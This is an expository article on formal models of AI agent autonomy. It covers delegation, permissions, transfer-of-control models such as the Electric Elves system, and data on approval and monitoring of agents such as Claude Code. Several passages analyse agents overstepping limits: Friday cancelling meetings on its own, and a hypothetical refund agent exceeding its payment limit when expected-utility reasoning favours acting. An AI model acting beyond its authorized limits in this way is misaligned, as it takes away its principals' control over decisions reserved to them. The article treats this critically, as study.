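# Formal models of agent autonomy with several dimensions: who acts, what is permitted and under what conditions

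## What autonomy means when work is handed to an agent

Formal models of agent autonomy describe how much an artificial agent may do on its own when someone hands it work, in terms exact enough for a computer to check. An agent here is a program or robot that not only gives answers but also takes actions, such as booking a flight, steering a vehicle or paying an invoice. A person who hands it a task also settles, often without noticing, who makes the decisions, who carries them out, what the agent is able, allowed and required to do, and when those permissions hold. Models with several dimensions treat these questions separately, while models with one dimension combine them into a single amount of autonomy that a designer can raise or lower.

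Between about 1999 and 2005, researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs and people work on shared tasks, drew most of the distinctions, often with robots, spacecraft or military vehicles in mind. Interest in the subject returned in 2025 and 2026, when people were giving agents built on language models access to their code, accounts and money, and had to specify what those agents were authorized to do. Another tradition, transfer of control, treats autonomy as the question of who controls a decision at a given moment.

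### Being able and being free

The word "autonomy" has two everyday senses, which *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010) calls self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do something without help. French speakers use *autonome* in this sense for a person who can live independently. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control. An autonomous region is self-directed even if it governs itself badly.

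A machine can be autonomous in one of these senses without being autonomous in the other. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, show this with NASA's early Mars rovers, which could do more on their own than NASA let them do. The consequences of failure were so serious that a sizeable team of engineers directed the rovers in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues use the term under-reliance for cases like this, where people or rules hold back a competent machine. The opposite error is over-trust, where a machine has more freedom than its competence in the situation warrants.

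Both senses also depend on the task and the setting, so we can say how autonomous an agent is only once those are specified. A robot may find its way unaided in an office and nowhere else. Even a thermostat has a fair amount of both kinds of autonomy within the one small job its designers gave it, but it would lose much of its self-sufficiency in an Antarctic winter.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers should choose an agent's autonomy deliberately and separately from its capability. They use "autonomy" only in the second of the two senses, the extent to which an agent runs without its user's involvement. An agent that scores well on every benchmark therefore has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a great deal if it works through calculations all day unsupervised.

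Usage data point to the same gap. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in the longest sessions of Claude Code, a programming agent, the time the agent worked before stopping rose within three months from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across releases of new models, whereas better models alone would be expected to produce a jump at each release. Anthropic infers that existing models could already work with more autonomy than they exercised in practice. That seems right, but duration is a crude measure of autonomy because it doesn't distinguish 45 minutes of reading files from 45 minutes of changing a live database. Neglect tolerance, a measure used in robotics, has the same weakness. Goodrich and Schultz's survey *Human-Robot Interaction* (2007) describes it as the time for which people can leave a robot without attention.

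According to Bradshaw and colleagues, Michael Luck and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which an autonomous agent must generate its own goals. That definition may suit a general theory of agency, but it is less useful for delegated work, where someone else normally sets the goal and the open question is how much freedom the agent has in pursuing it.

### The vocabulary of a delegation

An example in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on identity and accountability for AI agents, illustrates most of the vocabulary. Alice owns a trading agent, AgentX, and authorizes it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. Alice is the *principal*, the person or organization that an agent acts for and gets its authority from. Alice and AgentX are both *actors*, people or artificial agents that can carry out an action. The *permission*, what AgentX may do, is to trade up to the limit. The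 time window is a *condition*, a fact about the situation, time or evidence that a permission or obligation depends on. When the window closes, the permission lapses without anyone withdrawing it. Conditions can also concern things other than time. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which sets out a scheme for authorizing AI agents, gives the example of authority that an agent can use only where the region is the EU, and treats an expiry date as the same kind of condition.

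AgentX may still be unable to trade. Its *capability*, what it is able to do in the present situation, depends on whether the exchange is open, the software works and the account holds any money. An agent may be able to do more than it is permitted to do, or less. If Alice has given AgentX a password that opens the whole account, which holds half a million dollars, the agent is able to trade ten times as much as it is permitted to. If the account holds only $300, AgentX has permission to trade far more money than is available.

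An *obligation* is what an actor must do, whether or not it would otherwise have done it. For example, Alice might require AgentX to send her a written record of every trade. An actor may also be unable to meet an obligation: if the mail server is down, AgentX must still send Alice the record but cannot. A *rule* is a declared permission, prohibition or obligation. Papers on KAoS, a system for governing software agents, call such a rule a policy. KAoS represents permissions and obligations as sets of actions.

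*Delegation* here means that one party hands a task, a goal or a decision to another. The definition is kept minimal because writers disagree about what else is transferred with the task. In Christopher Miller's *Delegation Architectures* (2005), a supervisor who delegates sets the agenda and gives the subordinate some choice in how to meet it, but keeps overall responsibility for the outcome and the corresponding authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists responsibility and accountability among the things that delegation transfers. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) is closer to Miller's view, in that the principal hands over a bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act but retains the authority recorded in the mandate.

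This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "responsible". A manager can make an employee responsible for a task and still answer for the result to everyone outside the firm. With machines, the disagreement is also substantive. Bradshaw and colleagues hold that only people bear responsibility for consequences and only people decide how authority passes to a machine. If they are right, delegating to an AI agent can transfer the work and some of the decisions, but a person remains accountable for the result regardless of the contract's terms.

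There is more agreement on the limits of an agent's authority. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns agents that use a person's online accounts, states them most plainly. The agent represents the account holder and does not become a new account holder. It can do only what the account holder could already do, and the account holder must be able to withdraw the authorization. *Delegation Rights* argues that delegation without this power to withdraw starts to resemble giving the account away.

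Finally, a delegation's terms can change after work has begun. Changing an agent's autonomy while it is working is called *adjustable autonomy*. Johnson and colleagues note that either the human or the machine may start the change, and that what changes is self-directedness, since giving a robot permission does not make it more competent. Alice could adjust AgentX's autonomy by lowering its limit in a volatile market, requiring a report after each trade, or making the next decision herself. Only the last transfers control, because in the first two cases AgentX still decides, though on different terms.

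### One scale with ten steps

Most attempts to measure autonomy on a single scale descend from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Some of that work needed corrections faster than a picture could travel up to the operator and a command back down, so the machine had to handle part of it alone. The question was which part, and on what footing with the human. The ten-step scale is an answer to the second half of that question. In the version that Goodrich and Schultz give, it runs roughly as follows:

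1. The human does everything and the computer gives no help.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer cuts them down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to object, and then acts.
7. The computer acts and must then inform the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only on request.
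9. The computer acts and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts alone and ignores the human.

The scale describes a single decision well, and people still use it, but it combines different matters in one sequence. Steps 2 to 4 concern who narrows the choice, steps 5 and 6 concern consent, and steps 7 to 9 concern reporting. No step has the agent both wait for approval and report afterwards. A designer might well want both, since a supervisor who approves an action does not yet know whether it will succeed.

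Applying the scale to a whole job raises a larger difficulty. According to Goodrich and Schultz, Miller and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman observed that such scales fit the separate subtasks of a job better than the job as a whole, and that a level for the whole is an average over the subtasks. Miller's later *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (2005) replaces the ten steps with seven categories of authority, from "full", where the subordinate need not report, down to "none". Its example is a mission in which a drone flies over a target and photographs it. The machine might need approval for its plan to get an aircraft into the air, have full authority over the flight to the target, only recommend how to take the photograph, and handle the final stage freely so long as it informs the supervisor.

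Numbering Miller's categories from 1 ("full") to 7 ("none") gives those four subtasks scores of 4, 1, 5 and 2, with a mean of 3. Category 3 is "override", in which the machine proceeds unless the supervisor steps in, and it describes none of the four. Averaging ranks is dubious arithmetic, but anyone who assigns one level to a whole mission is doing something like it. An operator who relied on the average would expect the machine to go ahead with the photograph, when it is waiting for a human to choose.

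A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which Bradshaw and colleagues quote at length, complained that people often misread the levels as meaning that a vehicle operates at a single level throughout. The scale's inventors are not much to blame for this. The task force recommended that the Department of Defense stop debating definitions of levels. This was the unanimous judgment of a committee of retired officers, engineers and academics, not the result of an experiment. Researchers have continued to define levels since then. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, for example, rank AI agents on five levels by the role left to the user, from operator to observer.

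Even for a single subtask, where no averaging occurs, a level leaves out most of what a principal needs to settle. Miller observes that Sheridan's levels describe the relation between human and machine but specify little about what each does. In his own account, automation can increase in any of three ways. The machine can take on a broader task. For example, "Get me to LAX on Monday" leaves more to a subordinate than an instruction to book a particular kind of flight through a particular website. The machine can also work with fewer approvals, which is what Sheridan's ten levels cover. Or it can control more resources, as when a subordinate may commit $5,000 of the company's credit instead of $100.

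Suppose a company runs two purchasing agents, each of which buys what it judges necessary and must then inform a manager. The first may spend up to $100 per order, with approved suppliers only, during office hours. The second may spend up to $5,000 per order, with any supplier, at any time. Both are at step 7 of the scale, but a mistaken order by the second agent can cost fifty times as much, go to an unapproved supplier, and be placed at night, when the manager who receives the notice is asleep.

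The order of the steps can mislead as well. An agent that buys $10 of coffee a week and never tells anyone is at step 10, while one that prepares $5,000 orders for a manager to approve is at step 5. The first has more autonomy on this scale, but few companies would worry about it more than the second. A higher step means less human involvement, but how much that matters depends on what the agent is permitted to do and under what conditions, which the scale doesn't measure.

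### A refund agent

In a made-up example, a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent may pay up to $200 for a single refund and up to $1,000 in a day. A supervisor decides anything larger. The agent must tell the customer after every refund.

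## Transfer of control: deciding who decides, and when

Models of transfer of control calculate when the right to make a decision should pass from one actor to another. For example, a customer asks the refund agent for $350, which is above the agent's limit. The agent asks the supervisor, who doesn't answer. The agent can then keep waiting, decide alone, or ask the customer for more time.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) presents the central model. The model grew out of Electric Elves, a system of software agents that helped a research group at the University of Southern California with its meetings, presentations and lunch orders.

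### Why one handover was not enough

Each member of the group had an agent named Friday. Friday's hardest task was deciding whether its user would reach a meeting on time. Users usually knew better than Friday, but asking meant interrupting them, and they didn't always answer. The other attendees might already be waiting.

In the first version, Friday learned from examples. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and the action its user preferred, and asked the user whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program used this data to build two decision trees (branching sequences of tests), one to choose the action and one to choose whether to leave the decision to the user. When Friday left a decision to a user who never replied, it waited indefinitely, which kept everyone in the meeting room waiting too. The team then added a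 time limit, so that Friday acted alone after five minutes without an answer.

This version failed badly once it ran around the clock. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director and volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the five minutes had run out. Another Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

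Scerri and colleagues blame rigid, one-shot transfers of control. The agent either kept the decision or handed it over, and when the time limit expired, the decision returned to an agent that was no better prepared to make it. The learned rules also didn't weigh the harm a wrong cancellation would do or how much the fiftieth delay annoyed the other attendees. More training data might eventually have taught Friday all the exceptions, but Scerri and colleagues expected that it would need a very large amount.

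### Strategies and their value

A *transfer-of-control strategy* replaces the single handover with a conditional sequence of steps. Each step either gives the decision to an actor, perhaps for a limited time, or changes a coordination constraint, which is a requirement that ties the agent's task to other people's. For example, if everyone must arrive at a meeting at the same time, delaying the meeting changes that constraint and gives the actor more time to decide. The sequence stops as soon as the actor in control decides.

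H stands for the human, A for the agent and D for a coordination change. H(5)A means "ask the human, and decide alone after five minutes without an answer". HDA means "ask the human, then delay the meeting, then decide alone". The time limit that failed was one of many possible strategies, and Friday applied it to every meeting.

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each:

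EU(s) = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt, for t from 0 to infinity

- EU(s) is the expected utility of strategy s, its average benefit to the whole team.
- t is the time at which someone makes the decision.
- P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t by whichever actor then has control.
- EQ(t) is the expected quality of that actor's decision. It adds up the benefit or harm of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability.
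- W(t) is the wait cost, the harm to the team from having no decision until time t. It never falls as time passes, and it stops growing at a deadline.

For each moment at which a decision might come, the formula subtracts the loss caused by waiting until then from the quality of the decision, then averages the results. For a strategy with several steps, the integral splits into one piece for each period of control.

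A coordination change has a price, C, and sets the clock back by some amount, V. If the agent makes the change at time Δ, the expression in square brackets becomes

EQ(t) − W(Δ) − [W(t − V) − W(Δ − V)] − C

The team doesn't recover the W(Δ) it has already lost, but from then on losses build up as if it were V minutes earlier. Suppose that keeping people in a meeting room causes a loss of 1 over the first five minutes, 3 over the next five and 9 over the five after that. If Friday postpones the meeting by ten minutes at minute ten, the loss over the next five minutes is 1 instead of 9. If the decision then comes at minute fifteen, the postponement is worthwhile as long as it causes a loss of less than 8 itself. Postponing would save nothing if every minute caused the same loss.

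Scerri and colleagues also derive conditions that narrow the search. An agent should eventually take a decision back if, at some moment, the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's decision over its own. If the loss from waiting grows steadily and the human is equally likely to answer at any moment, that condition holds either from the start or never, so an agent that was right to ask should leave the decision with the human for good. A coordination change belongs in the strategy only if it reduces the expected loss from waiting by more than the loss it causes. In the case they plot, it helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, since extra time makes no difference if the person will answer at once or not at all. No strategy is best in every situation, and for any number of coordination changes there is some situation in which exactly that number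 is best.

### A request for $350

Suppose the shop values the agent's own decision on the $350 request at 6 and the supervisor's at 10. Each minute of waiting subtracts 0.4. The supervisor answers at minute five with probability 0.6, and otherwise never. After twenty minutes the request lapses and is worth 0. Because there are only two possible outcomes, a short sum replaces the integral.

| Strategy | Calculation | Value |
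|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 6 − 0 | 6 |
| Ask, then decide alone after five minutes | 0.6 × (10 − 2) + 0.4 × (6 − 2) | 6.4 |
| Ask, and wait up to twenty minutes | 0.6 × (10 − 2) + 0.4 × (0 − 8) | 1.6 |

The best strategy is to ask and then decide alone after five minutes. In four cases out of ten the agent will then settle a $350 request by itself, and if it decides to pay, it exceeds its payment limit by $150. The calculation doesn't show this because the model's list of possible deciders contains every actor *capable* of making the decision, and the value of 6 measures the likely quality of the agent's decision, not whether the agent is permitted to make it.

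A designer who knows about the limit could take the agent off the list, but the agent belongs there for a $150 request. Something outside the model therefore has to store the rule and apply it to each request.

Another possible repair is to subtract a penalty whenever the agent exceeds its limit. If the agent would pay every time it decided alone, a penalty of 13 would reduce the value of the second strategy from 6.4 to 1.2, and the agent would wait for the supervisor. On a busy day, though, each minute of waiting might reduce the value by 0.8. Asking and then paying would then be worth −0.8 even with the penalty, while waiting out the twenty minutes would be worth −2.8, so the agent would pay. A penalty therefore discourages the agent from exceeding its limit, but doesn't prevent it from doing so when delay is harmful enough.

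*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) rules out this repair for the same reason. Its assistant chooses by expected utility between staying silent, asking, assisting and acting, but authorization cannot be only a soft penalty that a large enough benefit outweighs. While its authorization is unknown, the assistant may ask for permission but may not act on the outside world. Under such a rule, the refund agent has to wait for the supervisor, which is worth 1.6. The limit then leaves the shop 4.8 worse off on this request. That might be a good reason for the shop to raise the limit or find a second supervisor, but it doesn't entitle the agent to ignore the limit.

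### Finding a strategy with a Markov decision process

Three strategies are easy to compare by hand, but Friday had many more to choose from, and the best one changed as its user moved around. Scerri and colleagues therefore had a computer find it with a *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical description of repeated choices under uncertainty. It specifies the possible states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The solution is a *policy*, which assigns an action to every state to maximize the expected total reward.

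In a model of transfer of control, each state records who has the decision, whether that actor has answered, and the time. The agent can give the decision to someone, wait, or change a coordination constraint. Giving the decision to someone or waiting moves the clock forward one step and adds that step's penalty for waiting. Changing a constraint has its own penalty and moves the clock back. The process ends when the actor answers, which yields a reward equal to the expected quality of the decision, or when the deadline arrives.

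The refund case shows how to solve such a process by working backwards. At minute five with no answer, deciding alone is worth 6 and waiting longer only reduces that value, so the policy is to decide. At minute zero, asking leads to a decision worth 10 with probability 0.6 or 6 with probability 0.4, minus 2 for the wait. The expected value is 6.4, which is higher than the 6 from deciding at once, so the policy is to ask. Friday's computer used value iteration, a method that repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

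The process for a single meeting had 2,800 states, mostly because it divided time very finely. It used the user's location to estimate when the user would arrive. It penalized attendees' waiting, every rescheduling and every message to the user, with a larger penalty for a phone message than for a window on the user's screen. A fourth rescheduling carried an infinite penalty, so Friday could no longer postpone a meeting 50 times. In one resulting policy, Friday asks its user, waits, and then in some circumstances delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own.

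### Results from Electric Elves

Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were late or did not take place as planned, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes on its own. The agents also ran auctions to find presenters for the group's research meetings. They chose the presenter in five of the seven auctions and left the choice to a human in the other two, which involved unusual circumstances such as a first-time visitor.

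After the switch to the new method, the agents never repeated the catastrophic mistakes of the old one. Their remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a user a few minutes too early. This before-and-after comparison covered one small group, which included the system's designers. It is good evidence that the old rules were bad, but weaker evidence that this particular model was needed to fix them. Scerri and colleagues also admit that users' feedback was too subjective to show whether Friday's choices were optimal.

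The system had side effects that its utility formula did not count. Users felt they had less privacy because their location was posted on a web page, and some came to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late. *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) draws lessons from the project about privacy, adjustable autonomy and social norms in offices.

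The calculated values help explain why a single strategy had failed. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting alone was worth 14.8, asking first and then acting alone was worth 41.9, and leaving the decision with the user indefinitely was worth −277. For a large meeting in which an absent user had only a passive part, acting alone and asking first were both worth 14.6. These values rest on the researchers' estimates of costs and response times, such as an average of five minutes for a reply from the office and an hour from a handheld device.

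To test whether transfer-of-control strategies matter outside one office, Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible deciders. Each group included an agent that could decide instantly but less well than the others. In 70% of cases, the best strategy contained more than one transfer of control. The agent usually did best to hand the decision to the best decider and leave it there when delay did almost no harm. When the harm from delay grew quickly, it did best to give that decider a brief chance and then decide itself. Longer strategies were useful mainly between these extremes.

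Another experiment varied the penalty for rescheduling a meeting and counted the states in which Friday would ask its user. The count was highest at intermediate penalties. Friday can safely reschedule on its own when the penalty is low and rule out rescheduling when it is very high, so the user's opinion is worth most in between, where the choice is close.

The simplest strategy is sometimes enough. Three lines of code, which waited for the human leader and then decided alone, closed the bidding in the auctions at nearly the same times as the full decision process, because the auctions were very similar.

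### Several agents and one supervisor

Scerri and colleagues treat each decision in isolation, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A user who receives many questions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. This problem is more pressing now that one person may have several AI agents working for them.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that each lack one piece of information and share one human who is only sometimes available. In each period, an agent can search old records for the answer, ask the human, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also withdraw its question if a search succeeds. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner, since the answer can arrive while it works. In one numerical example, an extra unit of such work raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.75 that the human has to answer, so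 a low number of questions is a poor sign of a well-designed agent.

The order in which a human should answer agents' questions depends on the whole queue, so a priority score calculated from each task alone can't always give the right order. Suppose task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records, while task B is less urgent and its agent has a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the human should answer A first. If task C, which only the human can resolve, joins the queue, the human should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the human free for C.

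Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. On 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three standard rules for asking. These results assume that every answer is correct and that the agents know their chances of finding things. The human in this model only supplies missing information, so the model doesn't address who is allowed to decide.

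### One actor in control at a time

*Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) defines semi-autonomous systems as systems that can operate autonomously under some conditions but may need a human to reach their goals. A vacuum-cleaning robot that cannot climb stairs is one example. Such a system is in a live state as long as it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and at a dead end once it cannot, like a Mars rover that can no longer charge its flat battery. A system is *strong* if it takes human help into account in its plans and always stays in a safe state, even when people respond late or make mistakes.

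*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) models transfer of control as a Markov decision process in which exactly one actor is in control at a time. Each state specifies the situation and who is in control, and each action specifies what to do now and who should have control next. If the action names a different actor, the current one stays in control for another step, and a *control transfer function* gives the probability of each actor being in control afterwards. A handover can therefore fail. For example, a car may ask a distracted driver to take the wheel and still be driving a step later, in which case the model lets it abandon the attempt and pull over.

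The model also has a capability function, which lists the actors able to act in each state. In the driving example, the list always includes the human, but includes the car only on roads it can handle. A state is live if the actor in control is on the list for that state.

As in the refund case, the model does not represent permission separately. Zilberstein mentions that California required Google's self-driving car to carry a test driver who could take over at any time, though the car could complete a whole trip alone. A designer could represent a legal ban on some road by taking the car off the list there. The model would then treat that road as a dead end from which the car can never reach its destination, although in reality the car would arrive and its owner might be fined.

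*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), a later paper in the same line of work, does include permission in its model. A profile lists the levels of autonomy that the system may use for each action in each state, and the planner looks for the lowest-cost policy that uses only those levels. A shop could then require approval before its agent pays $350, and the requirement would hold however much the cost of waiting rose. Because each level applies to a single action in a particular state, the model avoids the averaging that makes one level for a whole job misleading.

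### Approvals and interruptions in practice

In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) propose transfer-of-control strategies to govern when today's AI agents act, ask for information, seek authorization or return control. They add that the models must then also cover permissions, uncertain tool results, whether an action is reversible, and whether a human is available.

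Data on how people share control with such agents come mainly from Claude Code. Its users can approve each action in advance, let all actions run automatically, or interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let all actions run automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

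Automatic approvals and interruptions therefore rise together as users gain experience. This looks contradictory on a single scale of autonomy, because automatic approval gives the agent more freedom and an interruption takes some back. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every action and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and new users start with manual approval by default. The figures compare users at different levels of experience, so they don't show that automatic approval itself leads to more interruptions.

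The agent also hands back control, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 12% of stops were due to missing credentials or access, and 11% were requests for approval. A count of transfers therefore includes cases where the agent couldn't continue, cases where it asked for permission, and many where it could have continued but the user might have had a preference.

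In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace manual approval of the agent's actions by default on most plans. The check blocks actions it classes as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user resumes approving actions by hand. One reason for the change was that users approved 97% of permission requests, though they rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them.

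Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6% stopped it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful. But the share who stopped the command also fell over the session, from about 17% when it appeared early to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

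That decline matters for any calculation that treats the quality of a human's decision as fixed. In the refund case, the supervisor's decision was worth 10 however many requests had come before. If fatigue reduced that value below about 9.3, asking would be worth less than 6, and the agent would do best to decide on the $350 refund at once.

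## Who decides and who acts

The supervisor who answers the request for $350 takes over only the decision whether to pay. The shop's goal of settling refund requests doesn't change, the agent still makes the payment, and a bookkeeper may check the next day that the money arrived. "Who" can therefore mean any of four parties in a single refund: whoever sets the goal, chooses the means, carries them out or checks the result.

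### Control over the decision

In *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, Barber and Martin refine the common understanding of autonomy as freedom from human intervention. They broaden this to freedom from intervention by any other agent, since the nearest human may be far removed from what one program in a large group is doing. They also require the agent to be actively pursuing a goal, so an undisturbed rock does not count as autonomous.

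No agent is free from every kind of intervention, so Barber and Martin specify which kind reduces autonomy. Others can change an agent's environment, influence its beliefs, or determine its goals and tasks. For example, a supervisor might freeze the refund account, tell the refund agent that a parcel has come back, or order it to offer store credit instead of cash. Only the order reduces the agent's autonomy, because it takes over part of the decision about how to settle the request. The order also changes the agent's beliefs, since the agent now believes the supervisor wants store credit, so Barber and Martin suggest classifying each intervention by its main effect. They admit this can be hard for someone who doesn't know how the agent works inside.

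In their final definition, an agent's autonomy with respect to a goal is the extent to which other agents stay out of deciding how to pursue it. They measure autonomy separately for each goal. A thermostat autonomously keeps a room within a temperature range, but it doesn't autonomously choose the range. People who argue about whether a thermostat is autonomous are disagreeing about which of these goals matters more. Similarly, the refund agent has full autonomy in settling a $150 request and none in setting the shop's refund policy.

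The definition is weak in its treatment of beliefs. Martin and Barber (2006), in *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, argue that an agent still has to interpret what others tell it and remains free to that extent. This is reasonable when the agent has several sources of information, but less so when one party supplies all of it. A customer who sends the agent a faked photo of a broken kettle may get a refund as surely as if the supervisor had ordered it, yet under this definition the agent has lost no autonomy.

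*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theory published in September 2026, separates instructions from evidence partly by their source. A message is an instruction only if it comes from an authenticated party with authority over the agent, tells the agent to act, and calls for action now. Any other message is evidence. Under this rule, a phishing email that demands an urgent transfer is evidence of a likely scam. An agent that follows the rule won't take tasks from strangers, but they can still deceive it, for example with a faked photo.

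### Recording who decides and who carries out

Martin and Barber record each arrangement as a *decision-making framework*, written (D, G, C):

- D is the set of agents that make the decisions.
- G is the set of goals they make decisions about.
- C is the set of agents that must carry the decisions out.

Making decisions here means creating subgoals, choosing among them and assigning them to agents. The table applies the framework to the shop, with the supervisor counted as an agent. In every row, the only goal in G is to settle one request.

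| Request | D (decides) | C (carries out) | Refund agent's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | Refund agent | Refund agent | Locally autonomous |
| $350 | Supervisor | Refund agent | Command-driven |
| $350, where both must agree | Refund agent and supervisor | Refund agent | Consensus |
| $150, with a parcel to collect | Refund agent | Refund agent and a courier-booking program | Master |

Transferring the decision on a $350 request replaces the agent with the supervisor in D but leaves C unchanged. A model that records only who is in control would not show that the agent still has to make the payment.

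Each goal can have only one framework at a time, since otherwise nobody could tell how to reach a decision, but an agent can belong to different frameworks for different goals. The agents in C have agreed in advance to accept tasks, and they face a penalty if they refuse. The framework does not specify how deciders reach a decision, so three equal deciders might vote or negotiate.

Martin and Barber also treat a goal as separate from the arrangement for pursuing it. They describe a robot whose goal is to get through a maze and a second agent that can alter the maze and has the goal of getting the robot through. The two may plan together. If they lose contact, the joint framework ends, but each keeps its goal and continues alone. In earlier theories of joint intention, agents adopted the goal and the agreement to work together at the same time, so an agent could not keep one without the other.

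Barber, Martin and Graser (2002) place the roles on a scale from 0 to 1 in their slides for *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*. Command-driven agents are at 0, agents in a consensus are in the middle, and locally autonomous agents and masters are both at 1. An agent that plans only for itself gets the same number as one that gives orders to fifty others, because the number measures an agent's share in a decision. C shows how many others the decision binds.

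Martin and Barber were mainly interested in letting agents change the framework while they work. The idea comes from contingency theory, the theory that the best structure for a human organization depends on its circumstances. Earlier research on programs had similarly found that central decision-making did well on simple tasks and where agents shared many resources, while distributed decision-making did well on complex tasks and where they shared few.

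Their experiments supported two hypotheses about the system they studied. No framework was best in every situation, and agents that adapted their framework to the situation could outperform agents with fixed or randomly chosen frameworks.

The experiments isolate the effect of the framework well because all the agents had the same capabilities, resources and expertise. For the same reason, they provide little evidence about the shop, which involves the supervisor because a person may judge a large refund better than the agent. The agents in the experiments also chose frameworks based on how well they performed. Martin and Barber count it as an advantage that agents waiting for orders could eventually take the initiative when communication fails. If a refund agent did this when its supervisor didn't reply, it would put itself in D for the $350 request and exceed its limit.

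The framework also lacks some roles a principal might want to assign. Martin and Barber leave veto power and required supervisor approval to future work, and they define no set for whoever checks the result.

### What one party hands to another

In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi say that one party delegates when it needs or wants another agent's action and includes that action in its own plan. This doesn't require an agreement. For example, a shop might stop emailing customers about returned parcels because the courier already does so. This is *weak delegation*. The courier may not know that the shop relies on it, and breaks no promise if it stops. In *strict delegation*, the agent knows that the delegator relies on it and commits itself to doing the task.

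A task can be written as a pair, x = (α, g), where α is an action and g is its intended result. Someone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and someone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action, though they may not know which. "Pay $80 to this card" specifies the action, while "make sure the customer gets her $80 back" specifies only the result.

*Closed delegation* specifies the task completely, so the agent only has to execute it. *Open delegation* leaves some decisions to the agent. The agent may have to choose the method, as when it is told to get the customer her $80 back. It may also have to decide whether and when to act, as in "refund her if appropriate", where it must work out what makes a refund appropriate.

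A delegator may leave open how a task is done to save effort, but often has no choice, because the task may require local, up-to-date facts that the delegator doesn't have, such as whether a card still works. Some openness is unavoidable with any autonomous agent, because it has to monitor and adapt its actions as it goes. In open delegation, the delegator also hands over some of the thinking, because the agent must find a plan and sometimes choose between several. If the delegator doesn't know the agent's plan, and the agent doesn't know the rest of the delegator's plan, the two can carry out a plan that neither knows in full.

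The delegator must also settle who checks that the task succeeded. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this check "control", which here has nothing to do with who makes the decision. There are four possibilities:

- The agent checks its own work. The refund agent asks the bank whether the payment arrived.
- A third party checks it. The bookkeeper compares refunds with bank records.
- The delegator keeps the check. The supervisor looks at the bank statement.
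- Nobody checks.

Who checks the work is a separate choice from how much of the task is left open. The supervisor could dictate every payment and never look at the results, or leave the method entirely to the agent and inspect every payment. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, the agent's autonomy increases when the delegator specifies less of the task, leaves more decisions to the agent, drops more of the checks, or hands them to the agent. Dropping a check and handing it to the agent both seem to give the agent more freedom, but they carry different risks. An agent that checks its own work will catch a payment that the bank rejected, but if it misread the customer's name, it may well confirm its own mistake.

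Falcone and Castelfranchi also distinguish two kinds of initiative. An agent may choose the right moment for a task it already has, for example by holding a payment until the bank's system is working again. Or it may help without being asked, for example by offering a customer a refund when it notices that the shop charged her twice. A shop could want the first kind without the second, since an agent that only chooses when to act doesn't add payments that nobody asked for.

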